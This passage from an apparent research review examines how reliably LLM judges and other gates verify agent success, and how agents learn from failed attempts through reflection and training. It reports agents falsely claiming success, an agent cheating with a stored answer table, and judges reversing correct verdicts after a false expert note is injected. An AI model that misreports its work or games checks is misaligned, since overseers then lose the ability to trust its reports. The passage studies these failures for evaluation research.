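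Advani tested five judges with five kinds of prompt, some of which included the full task specification. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.65 on tau2-bench. On AppWorld the judges reached only 0.54, barely better than guessing. They seemed to rely on signs that usually accompany success, such as a confident closing message or many actions, instead of checking whether the environment had changed as required.

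These results are consistent with *EvilGenie*. A stored table of answers is direct evidence of cheating, while a polite message saying that a refund has gone through is only weak evidence that it has. For the double charge, a judge that reads the server code might notice that nothing blocks a second request, but one that reads only the agent's summary would probably approve the patch.

### A judge with tools

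If the record doesn't contain enough evidence, a judge can gather more. For example, it could start the shop, send the same payment request twice and check the database, though it would still have to interpret the results.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges on agent runs from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and three sets of tasks involving databases, files and web research. Depending on the task, the judges could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. Without any interference, they were right 70.5% to 76.3% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded. These figures may overstate the judges' reliability, because about half of the cases came from SWE-bench Verified, where most of the runs had succeeded and a judge could do quite well by approving nearly everything.

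The team then added a note to the judge's instructions, falsely stating that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how many correct verdicts the note reversed, and how accurate each judge would be if every run it had judged correctly came with such a note.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy with false notes |
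|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% |

In Brown and colleagues' summary, the note reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts. On individual sets of tasks, the rate ranged from 3% to 77%, though the highest figure comes from only 47 verdicts. The most accurate judge was also the easiest to mislead. Sonnet 4.6 looks especially resistant partly because of SWE-bench Verified, where the note reversed only 10 of its 393 correct verdicts. On the other four sets, the rate was 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 40% for Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 had produced the SWE-bench runs itself, so self-preference might have made its approvals harder to reverse.

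According to a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, the main problem with the two Claude judges was that they reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it marked the run as a failure because the expert had called it one. The weaker judges more often investigated too little or invented evidence.

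Even a much weaker note, from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the run, reversed 8% of correct verdicts. So if a harness uses a second judge, it should probably hide the first opinion until the second judge has finished.

An agent's own claims of success might mislead a judge in a similar way. Brown and colleagues didn't test this directly, but there are two reasons to expect a smaller effect. On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes more often made judges reject good work than accept bad work. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 gave a false claim much less weight when it appeared as a message in the trajectory, where an agent's claims would be, than when it appeared in the instructions.

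Telling the judge to ignore earlier opinions reduces the problem, but it also makes the judge benefit less from correct notes. In the test of possible remedies, a one-line warning cut harmful reversals by Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a correct note fixed from 30% to 12%. The warning named the kind of error that the researchers were about to introduce, so it might work less well against other kinds.

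### Measuring the outcome

Some questions have no answer in the agent's files. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied such a case in July 2026. An agent repeatedly edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more users. After each change, a gate decided whether to publish it or restore the previous version. The agent and its tools stayed the same, while the researchers compared three gates:

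- The agent's own report. If the agent changed the files and explained why this would help, the gate accepted the change.
- A stronger model acting as judge. It read the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, and its instructions were to reject a change unless there was good evidence for it.
- Measured sign-ups. The gate accepted a change only if the number went up.

A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up, and the amount of text. The agent couldn't access the simulator, and the judge didn't see its results.

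Each gate had three runs of six changes, for a total of 54 changes. The agent claimed that every change was an improvement, but 30 (56%) didn't increase sign-ups. By coincidence, each gate faced ten changes that didn't help and eight that did. The counts below were calculated from the published rates, and the sign-up figures are averages over the three runs, which started from 33.3.

| Gate | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
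|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

One run shows how the agent's own report failed. The agent removed two unnecessary steps, wrote a clearer page and dropped a verification step. These changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added a line about other satisfied users, an email field and a customer quote. Each sounded like an improvement, but together they lowered sign-ups to 91.

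The judge was more selective, but four of the nine changes it accepted reduced sign-ups (44%), and it rejected three of the eight real improvements (38%). The sample is too small to show that the judge could tell good changes from bad ones at all. Accepting nine of the 18 changes at random would include at least five of the improvements about 32% of the time.

The measured gate was bound to have a perfect record, because the researchers defined an improvement as a rise in sign-ups and the gate accepted only rises. A second task with the same three gates is more informative. The agent had to meet five written requirements that anyone could check from the files, such as having an email field and using between 40 and 80 words of text. This time the judge made no mistakes, accepting every change that met another requirement and rejecting the rest. The agent's own report was still unreliable,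 since half of the changes accepted on that basis added nothing.

In an earlier version of the second task, the judge saw only part of some files, and 17% of the changes it accepted were unhelpful. These errors disappeared once the judge had the complete files, a list of changes and its past verdicts. This supports the idea that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the evidence it sees, although the researchers changed several things at once.

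Park and Choi conclude that better judges can't close the gap on the first task because the evidence they need isn't in the files. This is convincing for their simulator, since reading the files more carefully wouldn't reveal how it weighted the four features. It is less clear how well the result applies to real websites. The simulator gave no credit for persuasion, so a customer quote only made the page longer, which counted against it. Real visitors might respond to the quote, and a judge that knows marketing well might predict their behaviour better than it predicted the simulator's. The experiment was also a pilot with one agent, one judge and three runs per gate.

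Real outcomes are also harder to use than simulated ones. The simulator gave immediate results without noise, so even a small drop was visible. Real sign-ups vary by chance. If a change lowered the expected number from 104 to 98, random variation would still make the new page look better about one time in three. A company would need many more visitors, or a longer test, before it could trust the gate with changes of this size.

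The outcome being measured can also be the wrong one. When the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, measured sign-ups rose. The judge rejected a similar change because it would probably just add unverified accounts. In the experiment, this rejection counted as a mistake, but many website owners would agree with the judge. For the online shop, the number of double charges would also be a poor measure on its own, because an agent could reduce it to zero by breaking the payment page.

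### Learning from past outcomes

A developer who can't measure the outcome of every run can still use earlier runs with known outcomes to improve the checker. Advani trained simple classifiers to detect false success from how often different words appeared in a run. On tasks outside the training data, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. They caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flagged the same share of runs, and they were about 3,300 times faster.

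The records in Advani's study contained useful clues that the judges failed to use, which complicates Park and Choi's argument that judges fail because they lack evidence. But a classifier based on word counts only detects phrases that tend to accompany failure in a particular setting, not the reason a run failed. Those phrases may change with a new agent or kind of task, so the classifier would need new training data whenever the developer changed the agent substantially. Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs to examine more closely, which seems right.

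Past outcomes can also improve a judge's instructions. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) started with runs whose true results were known. A program repeatedly rewrote the rubric to make the judge's verdicts agree with those results, then froze it and tested it on different tasks. The judge's weights didn't change. One model with 7 billion parameters served as both agent and judge.

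On tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, the fitted rubric lowered the rate at which the judge passed failed runs from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half, and it amounts to a difference of only three runs. The judge's overall agreement with the true results didn't improve significantly (p = 0.248). In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the fitted rubric ranked runs slightly better, but a general rubric gave scores closer to the true ones.

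The evidence for fitted rubrics is therefore much weaker than that for Advani's classifiers. The main advantage of the rubrics is that a person can read them. If a rubric includes a rule to trust any run that ends with a confirmation number, a developer can see the mistake and correct it before using the judge on new runs.

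## Do agents learn from reflecting on failed attempts?

Written lessons sometimes help an agent when it retries a task it has failed, but they help much less reliably on new tasks. For a lesson to change what an agent does later, six things have to go right:

1. The agent notices that the attempt failed.
2. It finds the steps where it went wrong.
3. It diagnoses the cause.
4. The harness stores a lesson that stays true outside the original attempt.
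5. The harness puts the lesson in the prompt when it is relevant.
6. The agent acts on it.

If each of these happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only 26% of the time.

Suppose the agent in the online shop learns that the shop still charges some customers twice after its patch. It could store the lesson "grey out the button sooner", which repeats its wrong diagnosis. The lesson "make the payment server reject a second request for the same order" would be correct, but useful only for this bug. A more general lesson, "before editing a page, check what the server does if it receives the same request twice", might also help with the next bug if the agent sees it at the right moment and follows it.

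### Finding and diagnosing the mistake

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the first three links separately. Its 1,821 recorded episodes come from six environments: text adventure games (Jericho), a simulated household (ALFWorld), a grid world (BabyAI), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping and group travel planning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the main failures in each episode, and a human expert settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, then answered questions about the episodes.

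| Question | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent's performance have room for improvement? | 94.1% correct | 94.9% correct |
| Which steps went wrong? | 57% average overlap | 46% average overlap |
| What kind of mistake was it? | 55.8% correct | 45.1% correct |

For the last question, the prompt gave the model the correct steps. Both models passed fewer than 30% of episodes when they had to complete all three stages in order.

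The first result is weak evidence of whether agents notice failure. Every episode in the collection contained a failure, so a model could do very well by always answering yes, and the prompts for the adventure games included the agent's score and the maximum possible score. Agents are most likely to report a false success when they have almost succeeded. In travel planning, where agents usually completed most of the task, GPT-4.1 noticed the failure only 66% of the time and Qwen3-32B 60%.

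The models may be somewhat better at diagnosis than the table suggests, because the categories were hard to apply. In some environments, even the two models that marked the failures agreed only weakly on the kind of mistake. When a judge instead compared the models' one-sentence explanations with the correct ones, giving half credit for partial matches, GPT-4.1 scored 75% and Qwen3-32B 60%.

Newer models also misdiagnose their failures. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people inspect the lessons that agents wrote in October 2026 after failed attempts. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol blamed the wrong cause in 31% of its lessons and treated something that had contributed to the failure as a success in 21%. With the same memory system, the figures for the weaker Qwen3.5-27B were 39% and 30%. Nobody had told the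 agents that these attempts had failed, which made both errors more likely.

In one ALFWorld task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps going through every drawer, found the statue on a shelf, left it there, and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. The lesson stored for future agents was that the exhaustive search had worked well for finding the statue and that they should use the same method.

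An agent might avoid some of these errors by considering more than one explanation. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu et al., 2026) describes SAGE, a research agent that writes three to five explanations for a failed experiment, each with evidence from the run. A separate critic scores them, and a fixed rule determines whether to change the method, the experimental design or the hypothesis. SAGE produced usable measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for a system that used ordinary reflection. However, much of the gain may come from a separate code-repair process, which handles runs that produce no measurements before SAGE considers competing explanations.

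### Avoiding a known mistake

BenchTrace introduces the failure avoidance rate, the share of test cases in which an agent avoids a mistake like one it has already seen. The agent first learns from a recorded episode that contains the mistake. In some tests, it then goes through episodes without that kind of mistake. Finally, the harness places the agent in an episode just before a similar mistake occurred and lets it continue.

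A program decides whether the agent avoided the mistake. For an error at a single step, the program counts a failure if the environment returns the same observation as after the original error. For a longer failure, such as a loop, it counts a failure if the agent reproduces at least half of the original observations within a stretch of the same length. The program's labels were 81.8% accurate on 132 cases where a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed. They are probably less accurate on the ambiguous cases this check left out.

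The table shows failure avoidance rates with Qwen3-32B. Reflexion stores written lessons. EvoTest also rewrites the agent's main prompt and retrieves past episodes, while ReMem has the model sort and refine its memories.

| Environment | No lessons | Reflexion | EvoTest | ReMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho | 30.1% | 31.9% | 38.1% | 43.1% |
| ALFWorld | 15.4% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 27.4% |
| BabyAI | 24.0% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 14.6% |
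| ScienceWorld | 51.2% | 57.9% | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Online shopping | 57.8% | 53.7% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Travel planning | 33.6% | 35.9% | 37.1% | 39.5% |

Reflexion raised the rate by just over one point on average, and EvoTest raised it by about six. With GPT-4.1, which the team tested only on Jericho and ALFWorld, agents using Reflexion did slightly worse on both than agents given no lessons.

An agent can avoid a mistake without getting closer to its goal, for instance by wandering off elsewhere. It can also improve while repeating the mistake. ReMem had the lowest avoidance rate in BabyAI, but it succeeded in 33.5% of episodes, compared with 4.9% for the agent without lessons. The avoidance rate therefore can't replace the success rate, but it is useful on very hard tasks, where scores hardly change.

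For errors at a single step, agents avoided repeating the mistake in 48.5% of cases when the model had correctly noticed, located and diagnosed the original failure, and in 37.3% of the other cases. Noticing the failure made no clear difference on its own. Agents avoided the mistake slightly less often when the model had located it correctly (34.6%) than when it had not (39.6%). The published counts imply that when the model found the right step but misdiagnosed the cause, the agent avoided the mistake about 21% of the time.

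A confident but wrong explanation of the right step could well do more harm than a vague lesson. But these figures combine six environments whose avoidance rates without lessons ranged from 15% to 58%. If models diagnosed failures more easily in the environments where avoidance was already common, part of the difference would appear even if the lessons had no effect.

### Forgetting and transfer

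Huang, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agents forget a lesson as they go through other episodes. In the clearest version of the test, the agent returned to the same Jericho episode it had learned from.

| Method | No other episodes | Four other episodes | Nine other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| EvoTest | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
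| ReMem | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

The researchers conclude that agents forget early lessons. EvoTest's results fit this, since its lead over the agent without lessons shrank from 25 points to 8. But the agent without lessons, which had nothing to forget, also did much worse in the last column, so those test cases may have been harder. Judging by the percentages, that column also probably covers only about a dozen cases per method. The results are better evidence that the choice of memory system matters, because ReMem's avoidance rate stayed similar throughout.

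When the only past episode came from a different Jericho game, all six memory methods scored below the agent without lessons, although most of them avoided the target mistake more often. AutoSkill, which stores reusable skills, avoided the mistake most often (46.2%, compared with 26.7% without lessons) but had the lowest game score (17.6% of the maximum, compared with 23.9%). The gap in scores mostly disappeared once the agents had seen several different episodes.

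Two lessons from a detective game differ in how widely they apply. The first was to go north from the chief's office and treat the restaurant as a death trap, which is useless or misleading anywhere else. The second was to examine any object that a character hands over and read any documents, which would make sense in most adventure games.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness with ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. They gave each model tasks it had already failed three times, so it had to learn almost entirely from failure. Using one of three memory systems, agents wrote lessons after each failed attempt and then retried the task. The researchers also tested the lessons on held-out tasks.

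On four websites from the WebArena benchmark, 3.5% to 15.4% of retries succeeded, but most systems did no better on held-out tasks than at the start. In the simulated shop WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on held-out tasks fell from 31.1% to 23.8%. Qwen3.5-27B was an exception, rising from 21.6% to 32.2% with a system that kept a lesson only if it improved the score on a separate set of tasks. Extending the ALFWorld experiment to 800 tasks didn't produce sustained gains.

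When people removed the faulty lessons, agents solved slightly more of the tasks they had originally failed, but in four of five comparisons their scores on held-out tasks were no higher than without lessons. The remaining lessons correctly diagnosed the failures but were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Lessons from successful attempts transferred better than lessons from failed ones, perhaps because a success shows a complete sequence of actions that works. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the successful attempts came from easier tasks, which the model had already solved three times out of three.

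*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) found a more favourable result. It tested GPT-5.5 in November 2026 on requests that each required several tools. The agent had to search for suitable tools among hundreds and call them with the right inputs. After every 20 tasks, the model revised two lists of up to ten lessons, one from what had gone well and one from what had gone badly.

| Lessons in the prompt | Right tools found | Correct final answers | Turns per task |
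|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 68.1% | 6.1 |
| From failures | 81.0% | 71.0% | 6.3 |
| From successes | 78.7% | 72.2% | 5.4 |
| Both | 81.1% | 73.2% | 5.5 |

Each row covers 720 tasks, and every kind of lesson improved accuracy significantly. The three kinds didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, and lessons from successes helped it finish in fewer turns. In one case, an agent without lessons made a single broad search, found a tool for only one of three subtasks, and invented web links for another. An agent with both kinds of lesson searched separately for each subtask and found all the tools.

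Several steps in learning from failure were easier in this experiment. A wrong tool call produced an error message straight away, so the agent knew what had failed. The harness put every lesson in every prompt, so there was no risk of retrieving the wrong one. The tasks came from different domains, but all required the same skill of finding and using tools. It makes sense that lessons would transfer between these tasks even if they wouldn't transfer from one adventure game to another.

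### Retrieving a lesson and acting on it

An agent with a larger memory needs a way to select lessons, because retrieving the wrong one can make it do worse than an agent without memory. *STRATA* (2026) describes a ScienceWorld task in which a memory system called Hermes retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. Linking stored procedures to warnings about tasks with opposite goals raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

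Agents can also ignore a lesson in their prompt. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by corrupting what agents had stored. Shuffling or replacing full records of earlier successes usually lowered performance, but garbling the short written lessons, or swapping them for unrelated ones, often hardly changed it. Tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

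In a system that stored only short lessons, removing the lessons lowered the success rate of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But replacing them with meaningless symbols had little effect on the success rate, so the agent was apparently not using most of their content. A developer who wants to show that lessons help should therefore compare them with irrelevant lessons of the same length, as well as with no lessons.

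The researchers attribute the problem partly to vague lessons and partly to the model's tendency to focus on the current task. If they are right, it might help for a harness to store a short extract from a real attempt alongside each lesson. It could also store the lesson in trained additions to the model, as *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) does.

### Learning from experimental measurements

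Reflection seems to have worked better in simulated materials research, where the agent gets a measurement after every attempt. *MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent searches for new stable materials made from given elements. The agent proposes a crystal structure, and a fast simulation estimates its formation energy. The environment then calculates how far this energy lies above the convex hull, a boundary formed by the most stable known materials. A material well above the hull would tend to break down into others. In the main experiments, the agent can make 50 proposals per episode, and a material counts as stable if it lies within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull.

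In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Tan, Tsang and Qian added Reflexion-style lessons to an agent on this benchmark and tested it on 30 chemical systems, with eight episodes in each. Reflection led to 4.6 more new stable materials per episode with Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 6.5 more with Qwen3.5-122B. If these episodes also allowed 50 proposals, that is about 9 and 13 more successes per 100 proposals. Results also improved from one episode to the next, which suggests that the agents were using the stored lessons.

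It's less clear how general the lessons were. MADE counts a material as new if it wasn't in the starting set and the agent hasn't already proposed it. If each episode began with the same starting set, an agent could have scored by remembering which materials had worked before. That would still be learning, but closer to PILOT's notes on repeated tasks than to a better understanding of chemistry.

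There are two good reasons to expect exact measurements to help, although Tan and colleagues did not test this by comparing the same agent with and without them. First, measurements show how close a failed proposal came. If one proposal lies 0.12 electronvolts above the hull and another 0.90, a pass-or-fail test rejects both without distinguishing them. The measurements show that the first was nearly stable, so the agent can write a specific lesson about which family of compounds to explore next. Second, the agent gets a measurement after every proposal, so it doesn't have to work out which of 50 decisions went wrong.

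Frequent feedback may matter as much as precise feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) studies models that choose genes to test in laboratory screens. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether language models use the results of these screens at all. The new experiments compared models that saw which of their earlier choices were hits with models that saw only the choices. Frontier models benefited from the results, but less than a smaller system trained for this purpose.

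Measurements can also make a search too narrow. Reflection led the materials agents to concentrate on families close to the hull and to try fewer combinations of elements. This helped on the systems that Tan and colleagues tested, but they warn that it could fail where stable materials are rarer and more scattered. A harness could reserve some proposals for unexplored combinations, but this would only help if the agent complied, and Tan and colleagues list agents ignoring their own reflections among the recurring failures.

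### Blaming the right agent

In a multi-agent system, a reflection also has to identify which agent made the mistake. If one agent in the online shop writes the faulty patch, and a second skips the server test in its instructions and approves the patch, the two agents need different lessons.

Researchers differ on which step to blame when one agent makes a faulty edit and a reviewer misses it. *AgenTracer* (2025) looks for the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which would be the edit. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames the reviewer if its job was to catch the error, because the system could still have recovered until the review. The first definition helps developers prevent mistakes and the second helps them repair the checks, so they may want both answers.

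Models are better at identifying which agent caused a failure than which step did. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. When models read a whole run at once, they named the right agent in 51% to 55% of cases and the right step in 4% to 14%. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with much newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

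| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages imply that there were only 28 long runs, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The gap between naming the right agent and naming the right step is much clearer. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the long runs but the right step in only 10, so a lesson based on its answer would often reach the right agent but address the wrong mistake.

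Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activity contained more information than their answers. Qwen2.5-7B identified the right step in at most 14% of short runs, while a probe that read its activity identified it in 48%. Part of the probe's advantage may come from its training on labelled failures.

Agents also diagnose failures more accurately when they have more complete records. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including Magentic-One. Given complete records and the correct answer to the task, an agent that could search the record identified the responsible component in 65.9% of runs and the decisive step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs that each component had received, these figures fell to about 56% and 19%. Letting the agent rerun parts of the task to check its hypotheses raised the figure for steps from 30.3%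 to 33.3%. Failures are therefore harder to explain if a harness saves only what agents wrote and not what they read.

*RASO* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, presented at the planning conference ICAPS in 2026) describes a system that sets discounts and advertising budgets for products on an e-commerce platform. One agent diagnoses a product's problem, another supplies specialist information, and a third decides what to do. The third agent must write its reasoning as explicit rules, such as that a product with a holiday discount should also get a larger advertising budget. A reflection agent assigns blame by marking each rule as right or wrong before the system acts, and the agents can then revise their plan.

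To decide which agent is at fault, a judge scores the diagnosis, whether the plan addresses it, and whether the final action follows the rules. The agent with the lowest score is considered at fault, and training is meant to teach the reflection agent to focus its criticism on that agent. This method is easy to audit, but it depends on the judge's assessment, and none of the three scores covers the agent that supplies specialist information.

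All the agents used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. In offline tests, the predicted long-term value of the decisions was 0.85 without reflection, 0.98 with Reflexion and 1.16 with RASO. Removing RASO's explicit rules lowered its value to 1.09. Training RASO on the predicted value alone, without the judge's scores, lowered it only to 1.13, so assigning blame seems to have contributed little on this measure. The model that predicted these values also helped to train RASO's reflection agent, which probably biases the comparison with Reflexion towards RASO.

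Niu and colleagues then ran the system on the real platform for a week. The share of products that reached their target rose from 10.8% to 11.5%, sales value rose by 1.3%, and return on investment by 5.8%. These results are more convincing than the offline scores because they measure real outcomes, though the paper gives no margins of error. The comparison system didn't reflect at all, so the gain may have come from reviewing the plan again, whether or not the reflection blamed the right agent.

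## Can reflection be trained into the model?

Training can make a model better at correcting its work, though much of the measured gain comes from making fewer mistakes in the first place. A prompted model can write a sound critique and still not act on it. For example, the agent in the online shop might correctly note that the server accepts the same payment twice, then go back to editing the button. Prompting can give the model advice, but it doesn't make the model more likely to follow it. Training changes the weights so that successful corrections become more likely, even with no advice in the prompt.

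*Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, from October 2026, uses GAIA to test an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. The agent's success rate was 10.3 points higher when it trained its reflections into a small set of extra weights than when it read them in its prompt. Part of the gap may come from the agent expanding each reflection into as many as 24 examples before training.

### Why imitating corrections wasn't enough

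Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method, SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which became much less accurate when a prompt told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a new one. The obvious remedy was to train the model to imitate revisions that had corrected wrong answers. The table shows the results on MATH500, with repaired and spoilt answers as percentages of all problems.

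| Training | First answer | After revision | Repaired | Spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating repairs and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training the model only to imitate repairs didn't teach it when to leave an answer unchanged. Adding examples of correct answers that stayed correct prevented most of the harmful changes, but the model then made few useful changes as well.

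Imitation also trains a model on old mistakes, which may differ from the ones it makes after training. In a coding experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs after imitation training, up from 47.3%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes both answers itself, a program compares them with the correct one, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to find a shortcut, which is to improve the first answer and then never change it. SCoRe discourages this in two stages:

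1. Training rewards only the revised answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. This forces it to improve by revising.
2. Training rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α × (reward for the revision − reward for the first answer), where α is a positive number. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a repair earns an extra α, a spoilt answer loses α, and an unchanged result gets no bonus.

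Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and the paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between the two. Of this, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The initial loss was also unusually large. With Self-Refine's prompts, revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by just one point.

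Ordinary training on first answers reached 61.8% without any revision, so SCoRe's final score was only 2.6 points, or 13 problems, higher. But with equal computation, revision improved accuracy more than generating extra solutions did. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

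### Training an agent to recover

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained agents to recover from faulty tools and corrections by users. Their method, published in October 2026, has three stages:

1. **Collecting failures.** The team built 557 simulated services, each with a database, working tools and programs that check whether a task succeeded. They gathered 24,510 real tool errors from other benchmarks and made the simulated tools fail in similar ways. Nine models attempted the tasks. An analyser model compared failed and successful runs of the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules, each linking a pattern of failure to a corrective action.
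2. **Imitating verified recoveries.** The harness returns a failed run to the point of its first mistake, shows the model a matching rule and lets it continue. It keeps the new run only if the verifier confirms success, and deletes the rule from the stored example. The model therefore learns to act as if it had seen the rule. Other examples restart the whole task with the rule, or have a simulated user express it as a correction, which stays in the example.
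3. **Practising.** The agent attempts more tasks without any rules, some of them with faulty tools, and earns rewards from the verifier. The same model also rescores the agent's words with the rules in its prompt, and training reinforces the words that the rules make more likely.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B. Reflexion changes only the prompt.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Reflexion | Best other trained agent | Agent-Reflex |
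|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 11.4% | 6.8% | 16.0% (EnvACE) | 17.5% |
| tau2-bench | 26.2% | 34.5% | 54.6% (Agent-World) | 62.1% |
| BFCL V4 | 40.4% | 42.7% | 51.4% (Agent-World) | 52.9% |
| ACEBench | 54.0% | 64.0% | 72.5% (EnvScaler) | 78.0% |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1% | 75.4% | 80.5% (EnvScaler) | 82.5% |

Agent-Reflex's large lead over Reflexion on VitaBench, which covers tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings, is partly due to Reflexion doing worse than the untrained model. Agent-Reflex was only 1.5 points ahead of the best of the other trained agents there. Its lead on tau2-bench is more impressive, although Dong and colleagues had to reproduce Agent-World because its weights weren't public. On ACEBench, Agent-Reflex only matched Agent-World and EnvScaler on the step-level measure, at 85.0%, but it scored 73.3% on the turn-level measure, compared with 63.3% for the best of the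 other 8-billion-parameter agents.

It is less clear that better recovery explains these gains. With faulty tools or difficult users added to tau2-bench, Agent-Reflex's score fell from 62.1% to an average of 45.9%. The score of NoisyAgent, which is also trained with faults but without recovery rules, fell only from 42.8% to 37.6%. On the faulty version of VitaBench, NoisyAgent scored 14.2% and Agent-Reflex 12.3%. Agent-Reflex may lead largely because it is a better agent in general.

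Still, the recovery examples seem to help. Removing those that start in the middle of a failed run lowered the score on the faulty version of tau2-bench from 45.9% to 41.3%, the largest drop from removing any component. Some of that drop could come from having fewer examples.

### The model as its own teacher

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rescoring, but the advice comes from the model's reflection on its own attempt. The model attempts a task, learns the outcome and writes two to five points about what to do differently. It then makes an ordinary attempt without seeing the reflection. The same model rescores that attempt with the reflection placed before the task.

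For each token, a word or part of a word, the training signal is

log(probability with the reflection) − log(probability without it)

If the reflection raises a token's probability from 20% to 60%, the signal is about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 5%, the signal is about −1.4. Training makes tokens with above-average signals more likely. This method gives feedback on every token, whereas a single success or failure at the end of a long run gives little information about which step mattered.

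With Qwen3-8B, SRPO reached 64.7% on WebShop, compared with 54.2% for a version without reflections. It also solved 76.8% of ALFWorld tasks, 5.6 points more than Reflexion, and 31.2% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite, 4.4 points more. Adding reflections to an ongoing attempt instead of starting afresh lowered the WebShop score to 52.8%, which fits the earlier evidence that models copy failed work in their prompts.

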